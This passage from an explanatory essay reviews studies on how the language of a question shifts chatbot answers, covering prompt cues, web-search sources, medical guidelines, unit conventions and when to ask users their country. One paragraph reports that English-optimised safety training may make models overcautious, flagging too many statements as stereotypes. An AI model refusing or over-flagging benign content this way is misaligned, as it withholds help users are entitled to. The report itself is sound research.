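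Arif and colleagues next added a false custom to the prompt, such as the claim that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of suitable answers fell from 58–75 percent to 16–43 percent, depending on the model. To find out whether the false claim had erased the right answer or only overridden it, they stopped the later parts of the computation from using the words of the claim. This raised the share of suitable answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 18 to 58 percent, almost exactly the rate without the claim.

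The recovery came mainly from cases Llama had answered correctly when given only the country. In those cases, blocking the claim raised the share of suitable answers from 25.5 to 88.9 percent. In the other cases, the share rose only from 7.3 to 13.9 percent. This is causal evidence that a cue in the prompt can override a model's knowledge without erasing it. The experiment did not test whether the query language can do the same.

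### Wording, grammar and safety training

Some apparent cultural differences between languages come from the wording of the answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, had 12 models write stories and news reports about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. They collected cultural markers from the texts, such as apple pie, croissants and 李奶奶 (Grandma Li), and trained a classifier to predict which language each marker came from. They then removed clues from the markers without changing the models or the prompts.

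| Version of the marker | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

About a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing survived both steps:

(55.8 − 33.3) / (99.1 − 33.3) ≈ 34%

The original wording and names therefore account for most of the classifier's success, but some cultural content seems to remain. Only 6.6 percent of the stories and reports contained a marker, and Feng and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the differences.

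Grammar can be another clue. After the researchers deleted names and words such as "girl", a classifier could still identify the main character's gender almost perfectly in French, where other words change form to agree with gender. The classifier did much worse in English and Chinese.

Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, tested whether prompting a model in a culture's main language helps it recognise stereotypes familiar in that culture. They told four models which culture to consider (American, Dutch or Chinese) and changed only the language of the prompt. For the Dutch and Chinese cultures, prompts in the matching language did significantly better than English prompts in four of eight comparisons. But in nine of the 12 combinations of model and culture, the model did best in a language that did not match the culture.

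Dutch prompts worked better than English ones for American stereotypes in all four models. Llama's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.272 in English to 0.355 in Dutch. Dutch text is unlikely to contain more about American stereotypes than English text does, so cultural knowledge stored with the language cannot easily explain this result. The models' main error was calling too many statements familiar stereotypes. Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that safety training, which developers probably optimise for English, makes the models more cautious about such statements in English.

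A comparison of Llama before and after post-training partly supports this explanation. Its score for American stereotypes in English fell from 0.406 to 0.272, while its performance in Dutch and Chinese improved. This shows that post-training can affect languages differently, but not that feedback from a few countries is the cause. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the experiment did not vary who gave the feedback.

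Extra training on ordinary Dutch or Chinese conversations usually improved the results for those cultures. But extra training on English conversations also improved the results for American stereotypes, so the improvement may have come from weakening the safety training rather than adding cultural knowledge.

### Pages in the query language

The query language can also affect the answer through web search. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes how a chatbot can rewrite a question as several searches, receive ranked results from a search engine, and write its answer from them. The language can influence which pages the search engine returns and which of them the model uses.

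Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, examined which sources Google cites in the AI-written summaries above its search results. They asked the same health questions in English and in each country's main local language, and counted citations of websites with the country's domain ending, such as .jp for Japan.

| Country | Local sources, English query | Local sources, local-language query |
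|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

The country stayed the same, so the difference is good evidence that the language changed the sources. Zha and Chang did not measure how much the health advice changed, and their count misses local organisations with a .com address.

A page in the right language may still come from the wrong country. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that Spanish questions most often led to Spanish-language pages on American government websites. These could suit a Spanish speaker in Texas but give someone in Madrid the wrong helpline. Search also helps less in some languages. ChatGPT cited no source in a third of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana.

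The model may then favour some of the returned pages because of their language. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six models English questions with sets of relevant English documents. They then translated only the document that supported a particular statement and checked whether the model still cited that document for the statement. Llama 3.3 70B did so 85.9 percent of the time when the document was in English, 74.1 percent when it was in Chinese and 67.3 percent when it was in Swahili. The translated document had the same content, apart from any errors introduced by machine translation, but it was also the only one not in English. Ki and colleagues report that models also favour documents in the query language when that language is not English.

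An answer can therefore be wrong even when the search finds the right information. For the woman in Germany, the search might return both a German page with the right deadline and a Chinese page about mainland rules, and the model might rely on the Chinese one. In the experiments on false customs, attributing a claim to a guide to local customs reduced the share of suitable answers to between 5 and 7.5 percent, so a page that looks authoritative could override information about Germany from the model's training.

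However, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) found that most of the leading websites were the same across languages. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) suggests that an apparent preference for English may mostly reflect which language the relevant evidence is in. In one case, ChatGPT recognised that a user was in Tallinn but named no Estonian supplier when answering in English. Either English pages or the model's own associations could explain this.

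### How strong the evidence is for each cause

The strongest causal evidence concerns the model's internal processing and web search. In Gemma 2 9B, copying an internal state from a Russian question into the processing of an English question shifted the answer. In Google's summaries, changing the query language changed the sources. Neither result explains how the model came to associate Russian with Russian names. That association most plausibly comes from the training text, but the evidence for this is still correlational.

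Uneven amounts of data explain poor answers in Twi better than they explain mainland rules in Chinese answers, since Chinese has plenty of text. They also cannot explain cases in which adding one word produces the right answer. English-centred processing could explain the orange pumpkin, but so could a shared set of concepts learned mostly from English text. The evidence that human feedback from a few countries causes the effect is weaker still, because a proper test would have to vary who gives the feedback while keeping the rest of the training the same.

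Commercial providers could still be adapting answers to the user's location without disclosing it. For a model with public weights, outsiders could check this by putting the same questions to the provider's version and a downloaded copy, using connections from different countries. If the country assumed in the answers changed with the connection only in the provider's version, the cause would lie outside the model.

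## Whether answers should follow the language, and how systems can learn the user's background

Even if developers could control how much the query language affects an answer, they would still have to decide how much it should. Researchers have argued about this most directly in medicine. Bui and colleagues divide the work on multilingual medical models into two camps, one favoring the same answer in every language and the other favoring answers that fit the culture of each language's speakers. A third position is that a model should adapt only to what users have said or shown about themselves.

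### The same answer in every language

The main argument for consistency is fairness. People who write in Hindi or Swahili need information as complete and accurate as that given to people who write in English, but models often serve them less well. Bui and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 made more stigmatising judgments about mental illness, and rated depression as less severe, in Chinese than in English. Someone who is seriously depressed needs equally urgent advice whichever of the two languages they use.

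Critics reply that the shared answer usually comes from one country. Two of the benchmarks that Bui and colleagues review translate a Spanish medical licensing exam and keep the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones in every language, without consulting doctors elsewhere. A model could get full marks by answering every user as a Spanish doctor would. That does no harm in a question about anatomy, but guidelines differ between countries even for well-studied diseases. For example, to judge who needs treatment for osteoporosis, American guidelines combine bone density with a risk tool that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables.

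A defender of consistency can accept such differences by basing the content of an answer on the person's situation. Two women in Hamburg who ask about osteoporosis, one in German and one in Chinese, would then both read about the German tool, while a woman in Boston would read about the American one in either language. This seems the most defensible form of the position, but it requires information about where each woman lives.

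### Adaptation to the language community

Supporters of adaptation argue that a model which ignores the language falls back on another default, often an American or Western one, rather than becoming neutral. Bui and colleagues describe a benchmark, Africa Health Check, on which medical models recommended Western treatments even where local health systems would prescribe something else. According to the benchmark's paper, about 80 percent of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. A model that leaves out herbal remedies can't warn a patient that one may interact with a prescription drug.

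The example also shows a weakness of using language to infer a user's background. Many patients in Ghana or Nigeria would ask in English, and a model that followed the language would give them British or American medical advice. Adapting answers to the language works best for languages such as Japanese, whose speakers mostly live in one country, but it still fails those who live elsewhere.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. The first, consistency, was that answers to medical questions should depend only on current science, not on the language of the question. The second was that answers should refer to medical practice in the cultural framework to which the language belongs. The researchers also put the question to 11 language models, telling them to answer as a member of each profession. The table shows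 the average share that chose consistency.

| Profession | People | Models in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| Natural language processing (NLP) | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 53.7% | 83.6% |

Medical professionals' preferences also varied by country, with 65 percent preferring consistency in Germany, 53 percent in Spain and 43 percent in the United States. Outside anthropology, only the German medical group's preference differed significantly from an even split. Some groups were small, with only 21 NLP specialists in Spain, so a non-significant result does not mean that opinion was evenly divided.

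The models overestimated how many doctors and NLP specialists support consistency, so they are a poor substitute for asking people. Bui and colleagues also infer that a system prompt alone is unlikely to adapt a model well enough. This inference goes beyond what they tested, because imitating the spread of opinion among German doctors is a different task from applying a German guideline.

Neither statement fits a common view. The first leaves no room for national guidelines, and the second assumes that each language belongs to one cultural framework. A person who wanted German guidelines explained in Chinese could only say so under "other". The researchers assigned such answers to one of the two positions where they could, and excluded the rest. Participants also added 44 relevant comments. In 13 of these, they recommended keeping the medical content the same and adapting how the model communicates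 it, and in eight they objected that language and culture are different things.

Knoeferle and colleagues expect that adapting the style will make communication easier, but they also consider the possibility that users will pick up the model's style and lose some of the variety in how they write.

The survey measured what professionals prefer, and patients might benefit more from the approach that fewer professionals chose. Bui and colleagues found no study comparing how well the two approaches serve users.

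### Facts, guidelines and health systems

Dividing a medical answer into parts resolves much of the dispute. Bui and colleagues separate drug mechanisms from screening guidelines, and point out that no medical benchmark yet makes this distinction. The table extends it to other parts of an answer.

| Part of the answer | What it should depend on |
|---|---|
| How a drug works, and what dose is dangerous for a given patient | The medical facts |
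| When to start screening, and which risk tool to use | The guidelines where the patient receives care |
| Which doctor to see, and who pays | The health system that covers the patient |
| Which foods to suggest | What the patient eats and can buy |
| Language, level of detail and tone | The patient's wishes, with the query language as a first guess |

If the nurse in Vienna asks in Turkish how much paracetamol she can take, the answer should give the same warning about liver damage as it would in any other language, because the harmful dose does not depend on the language. It should use the Austrian product name and emergency number. The query language plays a direct role only in the last row of the table.

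### Adaptation to what the user has said or shown

The third position suits questions about values because a user's own words are better evidence of her priorities than her nationality is. Adapting to what she says also avoids treating a bicultural user as a typical member of either culture.

Relying on what users say about themselves works less well for short questions that contain no personal information. The chatbot must then assume something or ask, and a rule against guessing from the language could leave an American default in place. This approach can also burden people who have recently arrived in a country, who may not know which facts to mention.

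"Shown" also covers a wide range of evidence. A German postal code shows where a user receives her post. If a user is called Zhang Wei, his family probably has Chinese roots, but his name is weak evidence of where he pays tax. A developer who adopts this position still has to decide which clues count for which purposes, and whether the model can use them.

### Models that infer a background but do not apply it

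*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models act on such clues. It used units of measurement and currencies because these have a known right answer in each country. The ten countries were Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In one conversation, a user sends customer support a picture of a thermometer with both Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. He gives his name as Antoine and his phone number in the French format, then asks what the temperature is. The model should answer in Celsius, but if the name is James and the number is American, it should answer in Fahrenheit. The dataset has 3,672 conversations of this kind about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price.

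Miao and colleagues added the clues step by step. The model first saw the question alone, then a conversation with neutral phrases in place of the clues. It then saw one clue, two clues, and two clues with the rest of the conversation. In the last version, the user named their country outright ("I am from ..."). They asked each model to name the user's country and, separately, to answer the question. They scored only the unit, not the number. The table summarises the results for the best model in each of four families (Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Llama).

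| Information about the user | Right country named | Right unit used |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | Almost never | About 30–60% |
| One clue | About 80% | Much smaller rise |
| Two clues | Almost always | Still clearly lower |
| Country stated | Always | Gap smaller, except for Llama |

A model that used what it knew would combine the two steps:

P(answer | conversation) = sum over countries of P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

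If a model assigns a 95 percent probability to a user being French and always gives French users Celsius, it should give this user Celsius with a probability of at least 95 percent. The models often assigned a very high probability to one country but still chose a unit that people there do not use, although the prompt included an instruction to fit the answer to the user's preferences and cultural background.

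Also telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely solved the problem. The best models then used the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country, though smaller models still lagged behind. Developers may therefore gain more from making a model use the clues it already has than from giving it more.

Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in each country to play the chatbot, and 91.2 percent of their answers used the right unit. When the clues pointed to an American user instead, participants from the other countries were right only 75 percent of the time. Both figures exclude participants who misunderstood the task or got most answers wrong.

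All these conversations were in English. In a small additional test, the researchers translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen could easily name South Korea, France or Brazil from the language alone, but it still gave 29 percent of the prices in US dollars when it had no other clue, and 5 percent when it had two clues. The scoring counted France as the right country for French, so it would have marked a price in euros as correct even for a French speaker in Montreal who needed Canadian dollars.

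The models' defaults were also not consistently American. When given only the question, Qwen named the United States as the user's country in 94 percent of cases. Yet the models generally preferred metric units, while preferring the dollar for prices. The country a model names when asked therefore does not show which conventions it will use.

### Whether 6 PM is evening

Some expressions have no official meaning. People in one country may call 6 PM "evening" while people in another still call it "afternoon". Miao and colleagues showed models pictures of clocks and asked them to choose a time of day, and did the same for quantities with words such as "few" and "some". Since there was no right answer, they measured how often the answers differed between countries:

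divergence = pairs of countries with different answers / all pairs of countries

Ten countries make 45 pairs. If the clues for six countries led a model to call 6 PM "evening" and the clues for the other four led it to say "afternoon", the answers would differ in 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and the divergence for that picture would be 24/45, or 0.53. The published score averages this over all pictures and conversations.

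Divergence generally rose as the clues accumulated, though for some models it fell when the user stated the country outright. The table shows a related measure, the percentage of answers that differed from those the model gave in the neutral conversation, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Two clues | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
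| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

More than nine in ten answers therefore stayed the same. That may be too little adaptation, or it may be about right, since many clock times have the same name everywhere.

Some of the changes were not cultural. On a set of ten clocks, the first clue made Gemini replace "evening" with "night" for nine of the ten countries. Gemini seems to have reacted more to the presence of a clue than to the country it indicated.

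Miao and colleagues also suggest that some models lean towards their developer's country, because Chinese clues changed the answers of Qwen, a Chinese model, less than American clues did. When the country was stated, the change was 1.5 percent for China and 3.8 percent for the United States. This is weak evidence, because each figure has a margin of error of about 4.3 points and the change for Israel was also 1.5 percent.

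For diaspora users, the main limitation is that the two clues in each conversation pointed to the same country. A test closer to their situation would combine a Chinese name with a Hamburg postal code and check whether the model used them for different purposes.

### Ways to learn the user's situation

The simplest remedy is for users to state their country, which takes a few words, and for the system to use it. In the questionnaire studies, naming a culture brought answers closer to local opinion than the language did, and in the thermometer conversations it helped most models choose the right unit.

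Using what users say about their background fails when the model draws conclusions about them that the statement does not support. In the audit of personal advice, "I am from India" made the answers much more collectivist, though the users had said nothing new about their views. Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can reinforce stereotypes and overlook bicultural people. A chatbot can limit this risk by using the country for laws, prices and units, and the user's own words for values. It should also distinguish where users are from ("I am from China") from where they live ("I live in Germany").

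When users haven't stated their background, the system can estimate it by combining the language with an approximate location and earlier messages. ChatGPT did this well when it recommended German accounting software to someone who wrote in Turkish over a Berlin connection, but badly when its English answers over a Tallinn connection recommended no Estonian product. Location can also mislead, because people travel, use VPNs and ask on behalf of relatives abroad.

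Privacy is the larger concern. To choose between German and Turkish tax law, a service needs to know only which country's law applies. Inferring the user's origin is more intrusive, since a name or a mixture of languages can suggest a person's ethnicity or migration history. An employee may not want her company's chatbot to record that guess, and if the system stores a wrong one, it can affect later conversations without her knowledge. Showing users what the system has assumed, and letting them correct or delete it, would reduce the harm.

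Asking the user avoids most of the guesswork. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location when a question about public rules does not state it. Their audit did not include a system prompt telling the models to ask, and it involved no users, so it does not show how people would respond. Asking adds a message to the conversation, and some people will leave instead of replying.

The chatbot also has to ask the right question. "Where are you from?" could lead the nurse in Vienna to say Turkey when she needs Austrian leave rules. "Which country's rules do you need?" would work for both her parental leave and her flat in Izmir, but not for someone who lives in one country, works in another and does not know which law applies. That user needs to describe the situation so that the chatbot can work out the country or suggest an office that can.

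Wang and Suresh suggest instead that the answer state whom it applies to, as in "If you live in Germany, register three months before your job ends." The condition adds little reading time, and a user elsewhere can see that the advice is not for her if she notices the condition. She still has to ask again, however, and the condition does not help users who copy out the deadline and skip the rest.

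A short answer that covers several countries can make that second question unnecessary. In the audit of public rules, models gave many such answers when no system prompt required a single answer. The approach suits a simple comparison, such as the length of parental leave, better than a procedure with ten steps. It also doesn't help users whose country is left out. Suppose that 40 percent of a service's Chinese-writing users live in Taiwan, 20 percent in mainland China, 10 percent in the United States and the rest in many other places. An answer for the three largest groups would cover 70 percent of users. The other 30 percent, including the woman in Germany, would have more to read and still lack the rule they need.

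### When a question is worth asking

The system should ask when the expected cost of a wrong assumption is greater than the cost of the question:

chance that the default is wrong × cost of the error > cost of asking

In the invented example of Turkish-language queries, the chance that a user did not live in Turkey was 12 percent. Suppose that a question costs the user 1 unit of time and annoyance, that a tax error costs 20, and that a poor café tip costs 2. For tax, the expected cost of guessing is

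0.12 × 20 = 2.4,

which is more than 1, so the chatbot should ask. For the café it is

0.12 × 2 = 0.24,

so the chatbot should just make a suggestion. Put another way, a question about tax is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent, while a question about cafés is worthwhile only above 50 percent.

Stating the assumed country is a middle option. Suppose that reading the statement takes 0.2 units of time, that half of the affected users notice the mismatch and avoid the error, and that a direct question always prevents the error. The table gives the expected total loss for each option and adds a third case, in which a wrong form wastes an afternoon.

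| Type of request | Cost of an error | Guess silently | State the country | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 20 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Minor form | 10 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Café tip | 2 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, each approach works best for one type of request. A chatbot that always asked would waste people's time when they wanted a café, but never asking would do the most damage on tax questions.

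Location data can make many clarifying questions unnecessary. In the same invented service, a Turkish-language query over a Turkish connection comes from a resident of Germany only 0.4 percent of the time. The expected loss from a tax error is then 0.004 × 20 = 0.08, so the chatbot can safely assume the user lives in Turkey. Over a German connection, assuming Germany would be wrong 13 percent of the time, so the chatbot should still ask. It would need to ask for only about one tax query in seven.

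The inconvenience of a question and the harm from a wrong default are hard to measure, and averaging them in the formula hides who is affected. A question slightly inconveniences everyone, while a wrong default harms only the people it doesn't fit, such as the Turkish speakers in Germany. A developer who cares about that difference could give errors extra weight, which would lower the threshold for asking.

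If a user states her country once and the system stores it for use in ten conversations, the burden of asking falls to 0.1 per conversation, so the question is worth asking even for café tips. But the service then has to keep personal information that may go out of date when she moves.

### Developers' published policies

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs its assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a similar guideline from the February 2025 version that also covers stating assumptions. These instructions fit the decision rule above, though "as appropriate" does not specify when to ask.

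OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also calls for AI that respects local laws and reflects cultural norms and values. It does not address whether a model may infer a user's country or culture from the query language.

The two aims can conflict in an answer about unemployment insurance. If the chatbot tells a Chinese speaker "in mainland China, you need one year of contributions", it has only chosen which fact to present, and that fact is the same in every language. If it leaves out the country, it presents one rule to people who write in Chinese and another to people who write in German, as if each were the only one. Naming the country would help a localised answer comply with OpenAI's principle. The principle is less useful for advice about marriage or a career, where a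 model can change its emphasis without changing any fact.

OpenAI also promises to tell ChatGPT users when it has removed content for legal reasons or added information. The article does not mention countries that a model assumes by default. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to not using system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. That would limit deliberate changes through hidden instructions, but a default that the model learned in training works without a system message.

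Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as noted earlier, does not specify how the values Claude expresses should vary between languages.

OpenAI has begun to adapt ChatGPT by country. It is testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. A Russian-speaking student there could get explanations in Russian that match her Estonian lessons, without the model having to infer her country. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that the company is also working with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 on a version that would take account of the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates. That version could give an Indian engineer in Dubai the right labour law whether she wrote in Hindi, English or Arabic. But it would be a poor guide to her values, since most residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals.
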